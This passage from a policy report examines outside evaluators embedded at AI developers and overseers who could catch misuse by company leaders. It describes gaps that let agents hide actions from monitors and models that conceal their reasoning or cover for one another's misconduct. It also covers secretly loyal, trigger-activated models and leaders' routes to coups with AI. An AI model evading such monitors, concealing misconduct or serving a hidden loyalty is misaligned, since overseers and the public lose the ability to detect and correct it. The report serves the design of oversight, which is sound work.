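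A separate review overlapped with this investigation. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the computers they used never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the ones that affected its live safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

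OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in late October, about ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI could redact it, and METR and Redwood could not reveal on their own where any redactions were. They expect future reviews to be more open.

The rules on publication have both loosened and tightened. In June OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about its tests of the GPT-5.6 Sol model. In August METR could tell readers how much the redactions mattered, but the terms of the monitoring review removed that right. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Guide, though METR approved the final text. As long as each visit has its own contract, an evaluator's right to speak depends on the terms it can negotiate for that visit.

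### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting a team of outside evaluators with "ongoing access". They would have desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. He argued that outsiders need this access to verify that developers follow the safety practices they have announced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

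Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, Tom's Guide reports.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, which conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other business. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying the work is too urgent to wait for a settled funding system. Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. It is also discussing trials with METR and other nonprofits, which would fund their own work.

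This defence explains why Anthropic pays, but not why it chose a business partner. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client's fee, but a harsh report could damage its joint business with Anthropic, and the people who run that business would have reason to complain inside Accenture. Faculty's staff may well resist such pressure, though outsiders could not tell whether they had.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

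Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor what models are thinking, and let its researchers talk openly with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

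OpenAI says an internal investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns and said it would remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They also agreed with the letter about keeping models open to monitoring and promised to announce contracts with outside assessors within weeks.

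Korbak gives a different account. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. The researchers' letter adds that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

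Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI has not published its evidence, perhaps for legitimate privacy reasons, and the researchers naturally describe their own conduct favorably. The two sides may be describing the same acts. An engineer who answers an evaluator's question with a detail from an internal document helps the evaluator but may also break a confidentiality policy. Unless the company has clearly told her in writing what she may share, she can't know beforehand whether her managers will treat her answer as cooperation or as a violation.

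The dismissals could silence other staff whichever account is true. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Evaluators depend on staff to learn what the documents omit. The developer could partly remedy this by telling evaluators, in confidence, why it dismissed any employee who had worked with them, a practice modelled on the Basel Committee's advice about departing heads of compliance.

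### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI wrote that the assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Depending on the task, these might include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under September's White House accord.

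METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, so it may learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed access and examine versions of the model saved during training. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this review is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second, broader METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on the two agreeing on its scope.

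Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether its trained models behave as intended. The two organizations plan about eight more weeks of work, with wider access, in early 2027. Transluce may examine unreleased models but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to the newsletter thezvi. Its public findings will therefore omit a class of models that embedded evaluation was supposed to open to outside scrutiny.

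Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its staff will help monitor training runs and diagnose unwanted behaviour, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. This seems closer to technical consulting than to oversight. thezvi also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but the company might receive another such offer, which gives it some reason not to offend OpenAI.

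### Apollo's terms

Apollo published the most detailed conditions of the four. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice. The team will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
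- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

In the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected models, including unreleased ones, and versions saved during training. Apollo will also see relevant training data, test results, the monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems have flagged, and will get the computing power to run its own tests. But OpenAI can refuse access for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to the magazine Mother Jones.

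OpenAI also keeps the list of employees Apollo can talk to freely. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that Apollo can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on testing, internal use and detection. Each will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This improves on the monitoring review, where the evaluators could not say what OpenAI had removed.

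A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns from conversations with employees. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a manager had switched off the monitoring of a training run for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If the records were missing and OpenAI declined to confirm it, readers would learn that OpenAI had refused a request from Apollo, but probably not what the request was about.

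The rule is sensible, because employees can be wrong and an assessor should not publish gossip, but it could expose the engineer. If Apollo asked OpenAI to confirm such a specific story, OpenAI would learn that somebody had talked, and only a few people might have known about that weekend. After the October dismissals, many engineers would probably keep quiet. Apollo would protect its sources better if it could first check such a story in the records without telling anyone at OpenAI why it wanted them.

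All four claims concern what models do against the company's wishes. If a chief executive told a model to read employees' messages and it obeyed, that would not make any of the claims false. Apollo might come across the instruction while reading records of internal use, but its job does not include looking for it.

### Critics of the agreements and OpenAI's reply

Critics compared the November terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly. Balesni recalled that, in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had supposedly already granted.

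Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. This may be the weakest complaint. Countries can also refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets, and Charnock and colleagues consider vetting a reasonable precaution. A developer could abuse this power by rejecting every sceptical candidate, so assessors should be free to publish the number of refusals.

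thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had acted without legal compulsion. But it pointed out that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the purpose for which Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted there, thought the agreements reasonable as a first step towards something broader.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for checking its safety claims.

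Nobody had agreed on detailed rules, and a company hosting outsiders for the first time has good reason to begin with small projects. But the promise remains unfulfilled by the standard Altman himself set, because an employee who studies misbehaviour in models can message any colleague, stays longer than four months and doesn't need permission to discuss work in the corridor.

Full access to Slack is the hardest to grant, because its channels mix safety discussions with salaries, private matters and commercial plans. But an evaluator would also be likely to see staff there asking why a safeguard was off. OpenAI could let assessors run logged searches on a stated subject, which would reveal much less than open access.

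### Practice against the proposals

The table sets these arrangements beside the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues at the research centre GovAI and the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions.

| Subject | What the proposals ask | Practice by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas covered | Monitoring of agents, limits on what agents can do, and alignment (Charnock and colleagues) | Mostly monitoring and alignment, one system or training run at a time |
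| Access | The same as employees who do similar work, with a reason for each refusal (Charnock and colleagues) | Selected models, records and staff at OpenAI; employee-like access promised at Anthropic |
| Length | Continuous, or repeated visits of flexible length until that is possible (Charnock and colleagues) | Six days to four months; ongoing access promised at Anthropic |
| Other business | The developer neither owns nor governs the evaluator, and they have no other significant dealings (Forum) | Anthropic and Accenture run a joint business group |
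| Payment | Never dependent on findings (Forum) | METR takes no fees; Anthropic pays Accenture directly |
| Public reports | Detailed, at least quarterly, with narrow redactions (Charnock and colleagues) | One detailed report and one summary on OpenAI's agents; two reports due from Apollo |
| Follow-up | The developer publishes which recommendations it will adopt, then reports progress (Charnock and colleagues) | OpenAI told evaluators that it had made repairs, which they had not verified |

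Practice matches the proposals most closely on publication, at least at Apollo, and least closely on continuity. Charnock and colleagues argue that a developer's systems change so fast that findings from a short visit soon go out of date. OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring while METR and Redwood tested the old version. Charnock and colleagues also worry that evaluators who stay for years will lose their independence, and suggest that colleagues from outside the developer periodically review the findings.

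The Forum's conditions on money and ownership would not stop a developer from showing an evaluator very little. METR meets the conditions on fees and other business, but OpenAI still decided what METR could examine. Accenture may eventually see far more at Anthropic than METR saw at OpenAI, although it fails the condition on other business. An evaluator needs both independence and access, and no arrangement in 2026 clearly combined the two.

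In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels for rating how much an audit can establish. At the first, which they considered the best of existing practice in January 2026, auditors spend a limited time on one system and rely heavily on what the company provides. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

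The visits to OpenAI and Anthropic seem to fall between the first two levels. The evaluators saw more than earlier testers, but they examined only parts of each company and depended on it for their data. Catching a deceptive chief executive would require something like the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues think neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet, technically or organisationally. Their judgement is more credible because many contributors to the paper work for evaluators and might gain from more auditing.

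### Too few assessors, and who pays them

Until late 2026 evaluation was a small field. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Money has become easier to raise. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a company that measures how well models do particular jobs, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 within the year. But Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the field was "not robust enough right now".

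If six developers each hosted a team the size of Apollo's all year, the teams would need 36 people in total, not counting anyone needed to test new models before release or investigate incidents. Many of the people who could do this work already work for the developers, which can pay far more than a nonprofit. The work also keeps going to the same few organisations. METR has worked inside both companies and, according to Tom's Guide, is investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems.

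Developers' fear of leaks makes the shortage worse. CNA notes that they worry evaluators will take secrets to a competitor. One remedy is a cooling-off period, during which former evaluators may not work for competitors of the company they examined. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under such a rule could pose less risk than a developer's own employees, who may be able to leave for a competitor at any time. Brundage and colleagues also want a cooling-off period before a developer's former staff may audit it. Both rules make sense, but they would shrink an already small pool of candidates, at least at first.

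Large consultancies could supply people quickly, which is a good argument for Accenture, but they tend to have many other dealings with big technology companies. The Forum's condition on other business would therefore exclude many of the firms best able to grow. The nonprofits that satisfy it would need years to hire enough staff.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the fee for one audit is less of a danger than what happens to the auditor after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" METR takes no fees, but its investigators still worried about whether developers would invite them back.

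### AI tools that read the logs

Evaluators have partly made up for their small numbers by using AI. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. At one working day per transcript, three people would have needed well over a year to read them. The investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents and used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones.

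Simple errors are manageable if people check enough of the work. A greater difficulty is that most logs are harmless, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose an AI reads a million records, of which 100 show serious misconduct. If it catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it would flag 80 real cases along with about 10,000 false alarms, and miss 20 cases. Three people could not read that many records closely during a short visit, so they would have to trust another round of automatic sorting.

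The model doing the reading may also share the faults of the models it reads about. OpenAI supplied the credits for METR's analysis, so OpenAI's models presumably did much of the reading. If models from the same developer had learned to conceal one another's misconduct, the analysis could miss the behaviour that mattered most. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern about training, where developers often use one model to score another and the scorer might help conceal misconduct.

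Evaluators could reduce this risk by using another company's model, but a developer would be unlikely to send its secret transcripts to a competitor. It might be better to run a freely available model on the developer's premises. That model would probably be worse at analyzing the transcripts, but it would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the models under investigation. Evaluators should also read a random sample of the records that the tool classified as harmless themselves.

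AI readers work best when they can see a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. In one METR study cited by Charnock and colleagues, access to the reasoning raised the average share of misbehaviour that monitors caught from 52% to 80%. But GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and at completing tasks without writing any. The dismissed researchers had urged OpenAI to preserve the ability to monitor models through their reasoning. If that ability is lost, evaluators with full access to the logs may still find out what an agent did, but will have much less evidence of why.

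## What an overseer would need to catch misuse by a developer's own leaders

Nobody appears to have documented a case of a frontier developer's leaders secretly using a model to gain political or military power. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would be unlikely to notice one. Any assessment of how well an overseer would catch such misuse therefore has to rely on threat analysis.

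The closest real case to this kind of misuse is a much smaller one from early 2025, when users found that xAI's Grok 3 had been told, in the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer seemed to confirm this. The episode does not show that Musk or any other leader ordered the change, but it does show how easily a model can be made to favour one person. Outsiders could discover the instruction because Grok 3 was a public product, and they could not have done so if only a few executives had used the model.

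### How leaders could misuse a model

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) considers who might have access to an unreleased model, from the whole company to selected teams, a few leaders or, in the extreme case, only the chief executive. A company may have honest reasons for restricting access, such as fear of leaks, but each restriction also leaves fewer people who could witness misuse.

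In one scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the company's next model. They may intend to abuse it from the start, or they may begin with ordinary company business and drift into abuse. The model writes persuasive messages, finds psychological weaknesses to exploit and plans complicated schemes. Because hardly anyone else needs to take part, there may be no paper trail.

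The most extreme misuse is a coup. Stix and colleagues draw on *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways a small group could seize power with AI. Leaders might have exclusive access to models far better at strategy or hacking than anything their opponents have. They might build models that obey them even when an order is illegal. Or they might train a model to be secretly loyal to them while otherwise seeming normal. If an army then used that model to run its equipment, the equipment would secretly serve those leaders.

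A coup of this kind depends on armed forces handing a great deal of control to AI, so it is the most speculative part of the analysis. Spying on a rival or manipulating a few legislators would require much less.

When a public product misbehaves, customers and journalists notice and the company often has to respond. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals. The model might not refuse harmful requests either. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), insiders may use versions without the safety filters that companies normally put on public models.

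### One executive, five questions

Suppose the chief executive of an American developer asks a trusted engineer for a private copy of an unreleased model without safety filters. The engineer reserves the computing power under an ordinary-sounding project name. Over three months, the executive uses the copy to identify legislators who are open to pressure, and then military commanders who might support an unlawful seizure of power.

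The table shows how well three kinds of overseer would probably catch misuse by a developer's leaders. The first is a monitor whom prosecutors installed after an earlier offence. The second is a hypothetical inspector general for AI developers, with the powers that federal inspectors general have over their agencies. The third is a compliance officer on the company's staff, with the protections that banks give theirs.

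| Question | Monitor | Inspector general | Compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anything record the use? | Probably arrives too late to influence what the company logs | Can demand records, but only if they exist | Could insist on logging in advance, if executives pay for it |
| Can the overseer see the record? | Only if it falls within the settlement | Yes, unless a secrecy exception applies | Only with the executives' cooperation |
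| Would the overseer understand it? | With engineers on the team | Knows how to investigate a cover story, but needs engineers too | Knows the company best |
| Whom can the overseer tell? | Prosecutors, without warning the company | The agency head and Congress | The board, where the executive may sit |
| Can someone remove the overseer first? | Not the company, but prosecutors can end the monitorship | The president can | The executive can, perhaps with the board's agreement |

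**Recording.** Developers' logs have gaps even when no leader is trying to avoid being logged. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents in March 2026, the monitoring covered only activity in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and missed the work of agents that other agents had started. Changing one setting could also make an agent's activity appear to come from elsewhere, so the monitors would probably skip it. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. But at a company with ten million sessions a month, 0.1% would be 10,000 sessions, enough to hide one executive's project.

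*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* proposes that developers log all internal use of their strongest models and analyse the logs. That would be a good start, but a private copy of a model could bypass the logging software. An overseer would need a second record that doesn't depend on that software, such as a list of every computer that has loaded the model, or of how much computing power each project used. Accountants similarly compare a company's books with its bank statements.

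This comparison has to be precise. If a developer has 100,000 AI chips and can account for the use of 99.9% of them, the remaining 100 might well be enough to run a private copy of a model for one person. METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power.

**Access.** Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that whoever controls access can effectively veto outside scrutiny. The executive in the example could do this without openly refusing anything. If the monitor's settlement concerns an earlier cyberattack, the company's lawyers could say that the executive's project is out of scope. They could tell an inspector general that the project is classified work for a military customer, which might be partly true.

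The overseer would need direct, read-only access to the complete logs and a list of every running copy of every model. Charnock and colleagues propose giving overseers the same access as the company's own risk staff, but that would not be enough to catch misuse by leaders, because the risk staff can't see the chief executive's sessions.

An overseer would need to understand the context of what it reviews. Lobbying and defence contracts are part of a chief executive's job, so an AI session about a legislator's donors could be innocent. If a project moves gradually from lobbying to coercion, no single session may look alarming.

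One remedy would be to require anyone using an unfiltered model to state the purpose first and get a second person's approval. An executive could lie about the purpose, but the overseer would then only have to notice, for example, that a "customer research" project was discussing army commanders. Such a mismatch is easier to spot than sinister intent in an ambiguous conversation, and easier to explain to a prosecutor. The overseer's team would also need somebody who understands politics or the armed forces, since an engineer might not recognise what was being planned.

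**Reporting.** Of the three models, the corporate monitor has the best reporting channel if prosecutors are interested in its findings. A bank's compliance officer can report a suspicious executive to the Treasury, but no comparable office receives confidential reports about how an AI developer's leaders use its models.

The problem is much worse if the executive is planning the misuse on behalf of the president, because the prosecutors and the agency head would then work for the person who stood to benefit. Stix and colleagues suggest giving selected government agencies information about internal use and, in high-stakes cases, a veto over some decisions. That would help against a company acting alone, but not against one working with the government. An overseer should therefore have the right to report to at least two bodies that do not answer to the same person, such as a congressional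 committee with members from both parties and a state attorney general.

Each of these overseers can be removed, as some inspectors general were in 2025. Preventing this may be impossible, so it would help to ensure that removing an overseer doesn't hide what they found. For example, the overseer could deposit sealed notes with a court every week, and the court could open them if the overseer lost the job or stopped delivering them.

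Charnock and colleagues mention depositing evaluators' notes with a third party, though as a way to stop secrets leaving the company. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before publication. Such clauses might persuade nervous companies to take part, but an executive with something to hide could use one as soon as the evaluators came close to finding it.

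### How many logs to read

Even if the logs exist, the overseer still has to choose which to read. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the choice.

Suppose a developer's staff and agents hold 200,000 sessions a month with unreleased models, and five of these belong to the executive's project. An overseer who reads a random share *f* of the sessions has a 1 − (1 − *f*)⁵ chance of reading at least one of the five. With a 1% sample, that chance is about 5%.

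Now suppose the 40 people with the most powerful permissions account for 3,000 of the sessions, including all five bad ones. If the overseer reads a random half of those 3,000, the chance of reading at least one bad session is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

| What the overseer reads | Sessions read per month | Chance of reading at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of all sessions | 2,000 | 5% |
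| 10% of all sessions | 20,000 | 41% |
| Half of the most privileged users' sessions | 1,500 | 97% |

Reading 1,500 sessions at 15 minutes each would take 375 hours, roughly the work of two or three people. Choosing the right sessions matters far more here than reading many.

The 97% is only the chance that a reader opens a bad session. If a reader would see what was wrong in only 30% of cases, the chance of catching the executive falls to about 56%. If there is also a 40% chance that the private copy never appeared in the logs, the chance of catching the executive falls to about a third. Hiring more readers would not help if the copy was never logged.

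"Most privileged" should be defined by what people can do, not by their job titles. It should include engineers who can make new copies of a model or change the logs, and agents that act with an executive's permissions. An executive who knew the rule might borrow a junior employee's account, so the overseer should also read a small random sample of everyone else's sessions.

### Checking models and checking people

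The evaluators who entered AI developers in 2026 were mostly looking for problems other than misuse by leaders. The executive's private copy of a model could pass in all three areas that Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to cover: agent monitoring, agent permissions and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intended).

The monitors would look mainly for agents that deceive people, evade controls or go beyond their tasks, but an agent that an executive was misusing would be doing its assigned task. Its permissions would look appropriate to reviewers who compared them only with that task. Stix and colleagues define misalignment as a departure from what a system's developers intended, so a model that personally served the people in charge would not be misaligned in that sense if they had intended it to do so.

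Apollo Research published Stix and colleagues' scenarios in 2025, so its staff know the problem well, but their assignment at OpenAI does not include looking for it. A legal framework published by Anthropic gives priority to biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research that could make these worse. A leader's misuse could fall under one of these headings, for instance if it involved hacking, but the framework does not list it as a separate risk. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* does include preventing dangerous use of its models "within Anthropic itself" as a goal.

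It makes sense to start with models because companies want help with models that misbehave, so they are willing to invite evaluators to study them. Evaluators can also run the same test on a model many times, which they can't do with a chief executive. Charnock and colleagues say that embedded assessments should eventually cover more than the three areas, and the access they propose would also be useful for investigating people.

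To catch misuse by a developer's leaders, an overseer would want to know who can switch off logging, who has done so, and who approved it. To look for a hidden loyalty in the model, the overseer would need a history of every change to its training data and standing instructions, with the name of the person who made each change. Testing the finished model is much less likely to work, because the model could behave normally until its input included a name or phrase that the testers had no reason to try.

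Stix and colleagues propose two new bodies for each developer: a team that monitors internal use day to day and a board that decides who may use which model. The board could review usage daily, audit permissions and receive alerts about unusual activity, much as banks monitor their traders. They leave open whether the board would be internal, external or part of a government agency. An internal board would be a poor choice for catching misuse by leaders, since the chief executive would probably have a say in who sat on it.

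They also recommend that fewer people have access as models become more capable. Restricting access makes theft and careless misuse less likely, but it makes the executive's project easier to hide. A developer could get most of the protection against both risks by limiting who can use a model while letting many more people see who is using it. An ordinary engineer could then see that the chief executive's copy existed and ask what it was for, without being able to open it.

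### Privacy, secrets and the overseer's own power

The most obvious objection to reading AI sessions is privacy. People ask AI models about illnesses, divorces and disputes with colleagues, and executives also use them to prepare confidential legal advice. Reading everyone's sessions closely would be intrusive, and staff might move sensitive work to tools that nobody logs. Reading the sessions of a few dozen people with exceptional permissions is more reasonable, especially if they can use an ordinary public model for personal matters. The overseer would also need a rule against reporting anything unrelated to its mandate, and a separate lawyer to handle legally protected conversations.

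Trade secrets are a harder problem because the usual protections can help a guilty executive. Charnock and colleagues note that American nuclear plants must escort visitors in protected areas, that inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable offices with read-only access, and that lawyers in patent cases examine source code on the owner's computers. They suggest that developers similarly supervise evaluators, log what they do and keep them away from unrelated work. If the company controlled these protections, the executive could see which sessions the overseer had opened, or keep the overseer away from the private project by declaring it unrelated. The company's secrets would be just as safe if somebody outside management, such as a court-appointed official, supervised the overseer and kept the record of what the overseer read.

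Leaks could do real damage. A collection of the most sensitive logs would attract spies and journalists, and an overseer might have to hand over documents in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues cite the American bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. The overseer could instead leave the logs at the company and keep only a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The overseer could then detect whether an executive had later edited or deleted a log, and a thief who stole the fingerprints would learn nothing useful. The fingerprints would help only with sessions that the company had recorded honestly.

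An overseer who can read everything a chief executive asks a model will have power too. The overseer could blackmail the executive, trade shares on the company's plans, or pass information to a political ally. A government that controlled the overseer could learn which of the company's abilities it could use for its own purposes.

The risk is smaller if the overseer can read logs but cannot run the models or give orders to staff. Opening an executive's sessions could require two people to agree, with each request recorded for a different body to review. These precautions would slow the overseer down, and one person loyal to the executive could block a search. A third person who could break ties would make it harder for one bad appointment to stop an investigation.

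## Legal ways to impose an overseer on an AI developer

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily admitted evaluators in 2026, and either company could decline to invite them back. An overseer who may have to accuse a chief executive needs a right of access that the chief executive can't withdraw. The table shows the main legal and political ways to impose such an overseer.

| Route | What must happen first | What an overseer could see | Position in early December 2026 |
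|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal case | Prosecutors charge the company, or it settles | Whatever the settlement or sentence specifies | No known case against a frontier developer |
| Civil injunction | A judge finds a violation, or the company settles | Records relevant to the injunction | California is suing OpenAI |
| Federal Trade Commission order | The commission proves deception or unfairness, or the company settles | Whatever the order specifies | Inquiry confirmed in September |
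| Attorney general's conditions | A charity wants to restructure | A committee of the charity's directors sees safety information | In force at OpenAI since 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress passes it | Unredacted records, staff and systems | In committee |
| State laws | The law takes effect | Mostly the company's own reports | In force in California; New York's starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission opens an evaluation | Documents, the model, possibly source code | Powers in force since August |
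| White House accord | The company cooperates | Whatever the company allows | Signed in September |

### Criminal cases and court orders

Prosecutors can demand a monitor only if they can threaten a charge, and an attack by a developer's AI agents is not necessarily a crime by the developer. The main federal computer-crime law covers people who intentionally get into computers without permission. If the agents acted on their own, prosecutors would have to prove that somebody at the company intended the break-in. They might find it easier to bring charges over what staff did afterwards, such as deleting logs.

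Leaders of an AI developer who used a model to spy on rivals would be committing crimes under existing law. But prosecutors could ask for a monitor only after discovering the spying, so the monitor could only guard against later offences.

A judge can also impose a monitor without a settlement. In 2017 a federal judge put the Californian utility PG&E on probation under a monitor, after a jury convicted it of pipeline safety offences and of obstructing an investigation. A judge appointed Apple's monitor after the company lost a civil trial. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack asks for an injunction, so a judge might have to consider a monitor in that case too, unless OpenAI settles first.

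Two decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington limit judges' power to appoint outsiders over a party's objection. In 1997 a judge appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, to propose answers to the main questions in a dispute over whether Microsoft had broken an earlier settlement by tying its web browser to Windows. Microsoft objected, and in 1998 the appeals court cancelled the appointment. It held that a judge has to decide the central questions of a case and can't pass them to an outsider merely because they are technical. The court was more willing to let outsiders help carry out a remedy after a judge has found a violation.

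*Cobell v. Norton* (2003) is closer to the problem of an overseer inside an AI developer. Native American account holders had sued the Interior Department for mismanaging money it held in trust for them. In 2001 Judge Royce Lamberth appointed a monitor, Joseph Kieffer, with the department's agreement. Kieffer could interview staff, collect documents and talk to the judge in private. When Lamberth reappointed him in 2002, the department objected, and the appeals court ended the arrangement. It held that a judge can't appoint someone to investigate one side in a lawsuit if that side has a serious reason to refuse. The ruling rested partly on protecting the executive branch from judges, an argument a private company could not use.

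An unwilling developer would be in a strong position to resist a monitor until a judge found a violation, and in a much weaker one afterwards. Even then, the monitor could only check whether the company was obeying the judge's order. A well-drafted order could allow for this by covering the company's records. If it required the developer to log every running copy of every model, for example, examining the chief executive's copy would be part of the monitor's job.

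### The Federal Trade Commission and OpenAI's restructuring

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, which could include a developer that breaks its published safety promises. Its orders often last 20 years and can require an outside assessor, as Facebook's did. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can seek heavy fines from one that breaks an order.

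An order also has to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to make its data security reasonable, because the order didn't specify how. An order to supervise executives adequately would probably fail for the same reason. A duty to log every session with an unreleased model and give the assessor direct access to the logs would be much easier to enforce.

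In September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the commissioners who would have to approve any order.

State attorneys general were also able to impose oversight on OpenAI, because it began as a charity and they protect charitable assets. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. In return, it agreed that the nonprofit would appoint the company's directors and that the nonprofit's safety committee could order extra safeguards or stop a release. On safety questions, the directors must put OpenAI's mission before shareholders' interests. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.

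A committee that can stop a release has more formal power than any evaluator who worked inside a developer in 2026. But nearly all the nonprofit's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the deal closed. The conditions apply only to OpenAI, and attorneys general could not obtain them in the same way from Google or xAI because neither was ever a charity.

### The FRONTIER Act: who and what it would cover

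The most detailed American proposal for a permanent overseer is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require the biggest developers to hire a verifier, a private organisation that the government licenses to judge whether they meet a safety standard. The bill sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Test | Outside scrutiny |
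|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Must report serious incidents within 72 hours; no auditor |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
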